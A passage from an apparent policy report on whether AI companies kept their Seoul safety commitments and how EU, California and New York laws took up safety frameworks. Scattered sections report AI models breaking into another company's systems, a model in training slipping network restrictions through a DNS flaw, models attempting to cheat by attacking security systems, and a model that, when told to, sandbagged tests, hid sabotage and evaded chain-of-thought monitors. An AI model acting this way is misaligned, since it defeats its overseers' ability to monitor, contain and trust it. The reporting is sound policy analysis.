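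Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission's AI Office is backed by a law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But the Act covers only models that companies put on the European market. A developer that kept a new model inside the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, would probably have no obligations to the AI Office until it decided to sell the model in Europe.

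## Did the companies keep the promises they made in Seoul?

The companies kept some of their promises. Twelve of the 20 that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, most of them close to the deadline, but many of the frameworks are vague about what would make the company stop. In 2026, before it had to act on its promise to pause, Anthropic rewrote that promise. The same year, OpenAI found that a new model might have crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, paused part of its work, and released the model four weeks later.

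### What the companies promised

The commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full, consist of eight paragraphs under three headings: managing risk, accountability and transparency. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can base them on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use it. The company must explain its choice, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the thresholds.

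A company may continue with a model that crosses a threshold if it judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below that threshold. It must refrain from developing or deploying the model "at all" only if no safeguards can do this. Suppose a company decides that a model must not help people with basic biology training to make a known biological weapon. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and find that it can provide such help. The company then trains the model to refuse these requests, adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and tests again. If hardly any dangerous help gets through, the company can release the model without breaking its promise.

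The companies agreed to set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate" and in line with relevant international agreements. Governments have not produced the shared thresholds they planned at Seoul, so the companies have had little to align theirs with. The companies also promised to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their models.

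The wording gives companies ways to avoid the commitments. At the start of the text, they reserved the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs as the science develops, provided that they explain the change publicly. Read literally, this lets a company abandon the promise in the fourth paragraph not to develop or deploy a dangerous model without breaking the commitments, as long as it publishes its reasons. The commitments also cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. A company that trails the leaders can therefore argue that it has no frontier model and doesn't need to write a framework.

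### Who published a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI followed that December. In September 2024, four months after the summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies with a framework and another 13 that had promised one in Seoul.

The count rose from four to eleven in about six months, reaching eleven by March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023. Only Nvidia has joined the list since March 2025. This timing suggests that the Paris deadline mattered, and it is some of the best evidence for the Oxford memo's argument that regular summits push companies to act.

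| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by March 2025 and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published a framework later in 2025 | Nvidia |
| Published something short of a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing at the latest count, in 2026 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

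IBM summarised its existing rules for managing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not accept either as a framework for severe risks, which is why some researchers say six signatories failed to publish one and others say eight.

The record also varies by country. Nine of the eleven American signatories have published a framework, but only three of the nine signatories from other countries have: Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, still had no framework a year after the Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing one.

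Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, kept a public tracker of the commitments. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI had published documents by then, so the complaint about them concerned the content.

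Governments persuaded the companies to make the promises, but charities like these have done nearly all the checking. The UK institute analysed what the frameworks had in common but did not score them. The British government last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, when it added the four late signatories, and the page has no record of who complied.

### Chinese companies

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted this but added that the problem was not specific to China, since eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish. That is fair, but the Chinese record is still worse, since only five of the other 17 had failed to publish. Two of the Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed only three days before the deadline, although that is no longer much of an excuse.

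Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. But Chinese firms have their own set of promises, the AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul commitments, according to a Carnegie Endowment article cited by METR.

American and Chinese companies have accepted similar principles, which is useful. But without published frameworks from the Chinese companies, outsiders cannot tell what those companies would treat as dangerous or how they would respond. If American and Chinese officials ever discussed limits on AI, the Americans could bring documents that define dangerous capabilities, however imperfectly, and the Chinese companies would have little to compare them with.

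### How strong are the frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists which of the twelve frameworks contain certain elements. Three of these elements correspond closely to the Seoul promises: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. METR checked whether each element was present but did not assess its quality.

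Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure quality as well. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes risk management in AI, and drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a vague one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

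| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
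| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements at the end of 2025. They are also the top six in the SaferAI ranking, although Microsoft ties with Amazon. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement makes both more credible.

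Even a "yes" in the table can mean little. Nvidia gets one for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", without explaining when that would be. Google DeepMind says it would accept a risk if, for example, its security matched what others apply to similar models. If every company reasoned this way, they could all lower their standards together. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk, so a model that offered only the same dangerous help as a rival's might not count. Microsoft comes closest to the Seoul wording, with a plain promise to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

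The median score was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are an ideal and that AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices than airlines or nuclear operators. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any framework on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 75 for audits and 0 for thresholds, and another scores 0 and 50, their averages are 37.5 and 25, but the peer ceiling is 62.5. The actual peer ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median, and a company could hardly dismiss it as unrealistic because AI companies had already written every part of it into their frameworks.

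The most serious weakness is in how the companies set risk thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The Seoul text requires that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody outside the company can do this when the threshold depends on such words. Accountability was also poor. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audits.

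These scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company would score well for a good framework it ignored, and badly for a short one even if its practices were good. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as SaferAI's staff disclosed. Rankings that cover more of a company's conduct give different results. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators, places Google DeepMind above Meta, as does AI Lab Watch, which gave them 20 and 5 percent respectively. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because it promised more in writing.

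xAI shows why it matters what happens after publication. Its draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber skills, and in August it published the final framework with those thresholds removed. It also released Grok 4 without the model card, a summary of test results, that it had promised. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had crossed them, but it is hard to think of a better reason to want thresholds that a company cannot quietly change.

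The final xAI framework still has numerical limits, which is why METR counts it as having thresholds, but they apply to the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. One requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Another requires only that its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK stay below 50%.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic's case is more troubling than xAI's, because Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of promise and its framework scored highest. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a series of capability levels, each with required safeguards. If the company could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

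Under the version of its policy in force at the end of 2025, Anthropic would delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the model needed stronger security than the company could provide and no temporary measure would do. It would not train an equally capable model until the security was in place. In May 2025 it had activated the stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, which mainly deals with help in making chemical and biological weapons, but it had left the higher levels largely undefined.

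On 24 February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic published its own plans in a roadmap. It calls them "public goals", not "hard commitments", and says it will openly grade its progress on them (Anthropic, 2026). An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

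Anthropic gave three reasons. It had found that tests did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. The Network's open questions about testing are therefore a practical problem for companies too.

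Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that when models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards. Instead, it wrote, government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" while policy shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Its last reason was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is not currently possible.

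The argument has some force, because if one careful company stops and the others do not, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models. But the companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds", and they made no exception for competition. Anthropic cited the possibility that safeguards would prove impossible as a reason to give up the promise, although the promise was made because of that possibility.

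Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was smaller than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He is right about the old wording, which means the best promise in the industry was already weaker than most readers had thought.

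Anthropic did not clearly break the Seoul commitments. It had not reached the point where it would have had to pause, and it explained the change publicly, as the commitments require. It was more open about this than most companies. Stelling and colleagues complained that some had weakened their frameworks without a list of changes or a clear justification, and Anthropic provided both. It also added reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, though its models at the time did not yet require that review.

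Anthropic did not withdraw from the Seoul commitments, so as a signatory it is still committed to a promise that it has removed from its own policy. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether the promise or the policy takes precedence. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, its fifth version in less than five months.

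Anthropic's second reason matters most for the open-channel claim. The summits were the obvious place for governments to coordinate safeguards that no company could manage alone, and Anthropic, which wanted this coordination, concluded that it was not happening. Anthropic had an interest in blaming someone else, but the Paris and New Delhi texts support its account of what governments were doing.

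### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to act on the promise it made in Seoul. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It is meant for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

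A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

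On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools, and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent.

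OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in July, in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, as a result, the company paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the work it monitored.

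| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week training pause and said that its largest planned run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group |
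| 20 September | Found that a model in training had got around network restrictions, and stopped training its strongest models for 11 days |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Some training and testing that met the new requirements continued throughout, as did other work on a smaller scale. Whether this broke OpenAI's own rule depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, by which time it believed it had the necessary safeguards. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out that a model is Critical should treat it as Critical and stop work until it has a standard to meet. OpenAI partly did this in August, which is more than any other company is known to have done because of a threshold in its own framework.

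The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for cyber help when people or programs tried to trick it, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other filters for requests the model failed to refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

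OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers often watch for bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI said that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules when nobody told it to. That matters, but OpenAI was still relying partly on monitoring, which Astra was better at avoiding.

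OpenAI did most of what it had promised in Seoul. It set a threshold, said publicly when that threshold might have been crossed, delayed part of its work, added safeguards and explained why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. The UK institute also tested Astra before release. The commitments did not require OpenAI to withhold the model, because the company judged its safeguards sufficient. No outsider had to agree, since under OpenAI's framework an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them.

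OpenAI was also changing the rules as it applied them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had good reasons to do this, since it had written most of the document in 2023, before it had any model that could test it. But a company has the strongest reason to revise a threshold when a model reaches it, which is also when the threshold is most useful.

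The September incident cast some doubt on OpenAI's judgement. About a month after the company announced stricter network isolation, a model in training used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded by halting the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by ITHome on the company's later account. This halt was broader than the one in August, although the August halt was over a model OpenAI thought might be Critical.

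It is hard to credit the summits with any of this. OpenAI published its first framework five months before Seoul, and Anthropic published its own before the earlier summit at Bletchley Park, so both companies would probably have had thresholds without the Seoul commitments. The summits had more effect on companies that had no framework before, but most of those wrote weaker ones. The summits may also have helped make frameworks normal, and laws in California and the EU now refer to such frameworks.

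On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree common capability thresholds, which individual frameworks could not provide, and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Careful companies would then not lose out to careless ones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The proposal is close to what the governments at Seoul had planned to work out before the Paris summit, and it addresses Anthropic's complaint that no company can hold back alone. OpenAI suggested that developers should first have to prove that they can monitor their models well enough, an area where Astra had done worse than the model before it.

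## Did any of the three lead to binding rules?

The EU, California and New York now have laws that turn parts of the Seoul commitments into legal duties with penalties. This strengthens the case for the summits, since companies can rewrite a voluntary safety framework whenever they like, but the laws have mixed origins. The EU's AI Act includes wording from the Bletchley Declaration, and its accompanying code of practice gives the Network a small role. California's legislators credited a group of experts in their own state, and New York's legislators then borrowed much of California's text.

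### What the laws require

| Rule | Date | Companies covered | Duty that matches a Seoul promise | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; Code published 10 July 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the Code, adopt a safety framework and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
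| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | For the main duties, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Write, implement and publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same revenue threshold as California | Establish and publish safety protocols | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

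The European duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to test these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. EU officials presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review.

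The Act does not specify how developers should carry out these duties, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a model for evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

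Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). According to the legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

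California's penalties are far smaller than the EU's. A company with annual revenue of 20 billion dollars or euros could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. The California Legislature (2025) capped its penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of that company's revenue. Bad publicity would probably still matter more to a company of that size than the California fine.

California also left out the firmest Seoul promise, which was to hold back a model that is too dangerous. But the law requires a company to follow whatever framework it publishes, so if the framework includes a promise to pause, the state could try to enforce it. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, though nothing in its explanation suggests that the law was the reason.

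### How the EU's Code compares with the Seoul promises

Like the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is based on a safety framework. Developers that sign must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached.

Suppose testers found that a developer's latest model, with its safeguards switched off, could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer might define one tier for that ability and a higher one for helping experts design a new pathogen. It would have to describe the safeguards each tier needs and estimate when it will have a model in the higher tier. It would also have to leave a safety margin when judging whether the risk was acceptable, since tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards.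 If the risk was still too high, it could not go ahead with the model until it had reduced the risk, and it might have to withdraw a model already on sale.

This is very close to the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, with an authority to check on it. It also addresses several weaknesses in the companies' own frameworks:

| Weakness in the voluntary frameworks | What the Code requires |
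|---|---|
| Thresholds that rely on words such as "severe" | Measurable tiers for the main risks |
| Quiet changes, as when xAI dropped its thresholds | A list of changes with reasons, and an unredacted copy for the AI Office within five business days |
| No regular check on whether companies follow them | A review at least every 12 months, including any breaches and the reasons for them |
| Little outside testing | Independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators |
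| No duty to tell a government about accidents | A first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber breach and ten for a death |

But developers still choose their own tiers and make the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. The Code is also weaker than the Seoul commitments on publication. In Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks, with some exceptions. Under the Code, they need to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

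The European rules are harder than the Seoul commitments on all three of Abbott and Snidal's criteria for hard law. They are binding and more precise, and they give the Commission, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice, the authority to apply them. California's law is binding, and the state's attorney general can enforce it, but it lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain.

### Traces of the summits in the EU's rules

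The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, EU governments approved their joint position on it in December 2022, almost a year before the first summit at Bletchley Park. But negotiators did not agree on the final rules for the most capable models until December 2023, a month after the summit, so the summit's texts could have influenced them.

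The EU AI Act evidently borrows wording from the Bletchley Declaration. Recital 110 in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the European Commission, lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", beginning with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same 14-word phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written it independently.

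The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Bletchley signatories had defined frontier AI in nearly the same way. This resemblance is weaker evidence, because the wording is fairly obvious.

Most of the rest of the preamble's list comes from elsewhere. The items on weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models and chain reactions closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 published on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. European lawmakers were collecting ideas from several international texts that autumn, including the Bletchley Declaration.

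A recital creates no duties, but it helps officials and judges interpret the articles that do. The Code's drafters cited this recital when they chose four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. This is the clearest case of a summit leading to a rule with a penalty, but it began with the Bletchley Declaration rather than the Report, the Network or the Seoul commitments.

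The Code mentions the Network by name. When signatories list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, or "other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the AI Office has endorsed them for the purpose. With that endorsement, the Network could warn of a new risk and companies would have a reason under European law to respond. But the Network's published work since the Code was published has been more about testing methods than new dangers. The Code still uses the Network's old name, which matters little because the Network is only an example there.

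The Report is linked to the Code through people who worked on both. Bengio was one of the three chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the Report's first full edition, was a vice-chair. Both worked on the Code while the Report was fresh in their minds. However, the Code does not cite the Report, and Bengio would have been an obvious choice for chair without it. The Report may well have shaped the drafters' thinking about which risks to include, but the Code's text gives no way to separate the Report's influence from Bengio's and Privitera's own.

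In a statement that accompanied the Code, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to copy the UK institute's recruitment methods. They praised the institute for attracting experts from leading AI companies although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models.

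The Code does not mention the Seoul commitments either. Velasco and colleagues claimed that the draft Code built on the promises from earlier summits, and the final text gives this claim some indirect support. In Seoul, companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in judging their models. Under the Code, a framework must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, affects the decision to go ahead. A company writing a policy for its own use would have little reason to include this. The similarity suggests that the drafters had the Seoul text in mind, but it is weaker evidence than the shared phrase in the AI Act.

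### Where the American laws came from

California's effort began three months before the Seoul summit, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In his veto message, as quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He objected that the bill did not draw on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The interim version of the Report, which offered much the same kind of analysis, had been available for four months. Newsom instead convened his own experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

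Wiener and his colleagues gave this group most of the credit for SB 53. In the opening findings of *SB 53*, the California Legislature states that the group "recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the law adopts key elements of the group's report. In the announcement by the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill. Statements by a law's drafters are some of the best evidence of where it came from, and these drafters credit experts in California.

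One small trace of the Report appears in the Assembly's analysis, which says that Newsom's veto message stressed the need to address the "evidence dilemma". That phrase is not in the passage the analysis quotes from Newsom, but it is the Report's name for the problem of having to act before the evidence is clear. It probably came from the Report, or from something that drew on it, such as the working group's paper. So the Report had at least given legislative staff a term for the problem, though they used it in an explanatory note, not in a law.

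The best evidence for the influence of the Seoul commitments is a press release from Wiener's office, published by the California State Senate. It states that developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily committed to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Here a drafter explains that a law makes earlier promises binding, which is almost exactly what supporters of the open-channel claim would hope to find.

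But the passage does not name Seoul, and all four companies had also signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, which included testing models before release. The mention of safety protocols fits the Seoul commitments better, since the White House commitments did not include a safety framework. Wiener's office probably had both in mind.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 as it advanced. The versions reproduced by CalMatters show that they first wanted companies to describe their tests in specific detail in a "safety and security protocol". The final law requires a "frontier AI framework", a term closer to the one companies had been using since Seoul. Legislators dropped a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030 as well. These amendments brought the bill closer to what companies were already doing, which made it easier to pass.

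The summits do not seem to have played any part in the politics of the bill. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and several other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

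Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York followed it. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's.

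The final version of New York's RAISE Act also uses California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, from as much as $30 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. But the act gives a new state office the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) pointed out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so developers' duties could become more detailed. Any link between the act and the Seoul commitments is indirect, through California's law. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI regulation, in SB 315.

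### Would the laws look the same without Seoul?

The main argument against a causal link is the order of events. The EU proposed its law two years before the first summit. The first company safety frameworks date from 2023. By the time companies met in Seoul, Wiener had already introduced a bill to make safety protocols compulsory. A legislator in 2025 could have taken the whole idea from these sources, and the Seoul commitments also drew on the companies' early frameworks. On this view, the voluntary commitments and the laws both came from work at a few companies and research groups in 2023.

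Several of the duties also have no clear counterpart in the Seoul text. In that text, the companies did not promise to report incidents to a government within days, protect employees who raise concerns, or tell an official about risks from their own internal use of a model. Lawmakers must have found these duties elsewhere, and the AI Act is an obvious source for incident reporting.

Supporters can reply that a law needs companies willing to accept it as well as an idea, and the Seoul commitments may have helped there. Most of the companies that have a safety framework published it in the months around the Paris deadline. Meta, one of the four companies that Wiener's office named, published its framework only after Seoul. For such a company, SB 53 required a document that it had already written. The law added little burden and put its competitors under the same duty, which is the "level playing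 field" in the press release. A legislator could also answer the charge of overreach by pointing out that the companies had already agreed to publish frameworks.

California's two bills give this argument some support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which legislators wrote before companies made their promises, and signed SB 53, which stays close to those promises. But by 2025 Newsom also had a new expert report, and the second bill was milder, so he might have signed it even without the Seoul commitments. Two bills are too few to separate these explanations.

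The reply fits the EU's Code less well. The AI Act already obliged developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the Code's drafters did not need the companies' consent in the same way. The companies' frameworks gave them a working format. The drafters called their own version the best framework of its kind and hoped it could be "a starting point for global standards". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also thought the Code might show which practices would shape global expectations. If that happens, other countries will be copying the EU's Code, and the Seoul commitments will be at most one of the Code's sources.

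The same evidence also supports a less welcome reading, suggested by Shaffer and Pollack's work on competing hard and soft law. If legislators find it easy to require what companies have already promised, they may stop there. California requires companies to publish frameworks but does not set limits on dangerous capabilities, and it dropped the audits. If the companies had promised nothing, legislators might have failed again, or they might have insisted on something stricter. The failure of SB 1047 makes another failure seem more likely, at least in California.

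The summits probably affected the content of these laws more than their existence. The European duties would exist without Bletchley and Seoul, though perhaps with a slightly different list of risks. California would probably have kept trying to regulate, because its effort began before Seoul and had determined sponsors. Seoul's most likely contribution was to make safety frameworks so common that requiring one no longer seemed radical. This effect was modest, and it came far more from the Seoul commitments than from the Report or the Network.

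### No treaty and no British bill

All these rules are regional or national, and the American ones come from individual states because Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. Congress could also override the state laws. The European and New York rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models there, whether or not those companies signed the Seoul commitments. For example, a Chinese developer that made no promise in Seoul would have duties in the EU if it put a sufficiently capable model on the market there. But none of these laws requires a government to do anything, or limits what a company may build for use in a country without such a law.

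No treaty has come out of the summits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but its negotiators had begun work before Bletchley. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not thresholds for dangerous models. The strong form of the open-channel claim is about limits that several governments agree together, and none are on record up to the end of 2026.

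Britain hosted a summit and runs a leading institute, and the Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. As of September 2026, more than two years later, the Labour government had no frontier AI bill. This is awkward for supporters of the summits, because Britain should have been among the first to pass a law if hosting a summit and running a leading institute made one more likely.

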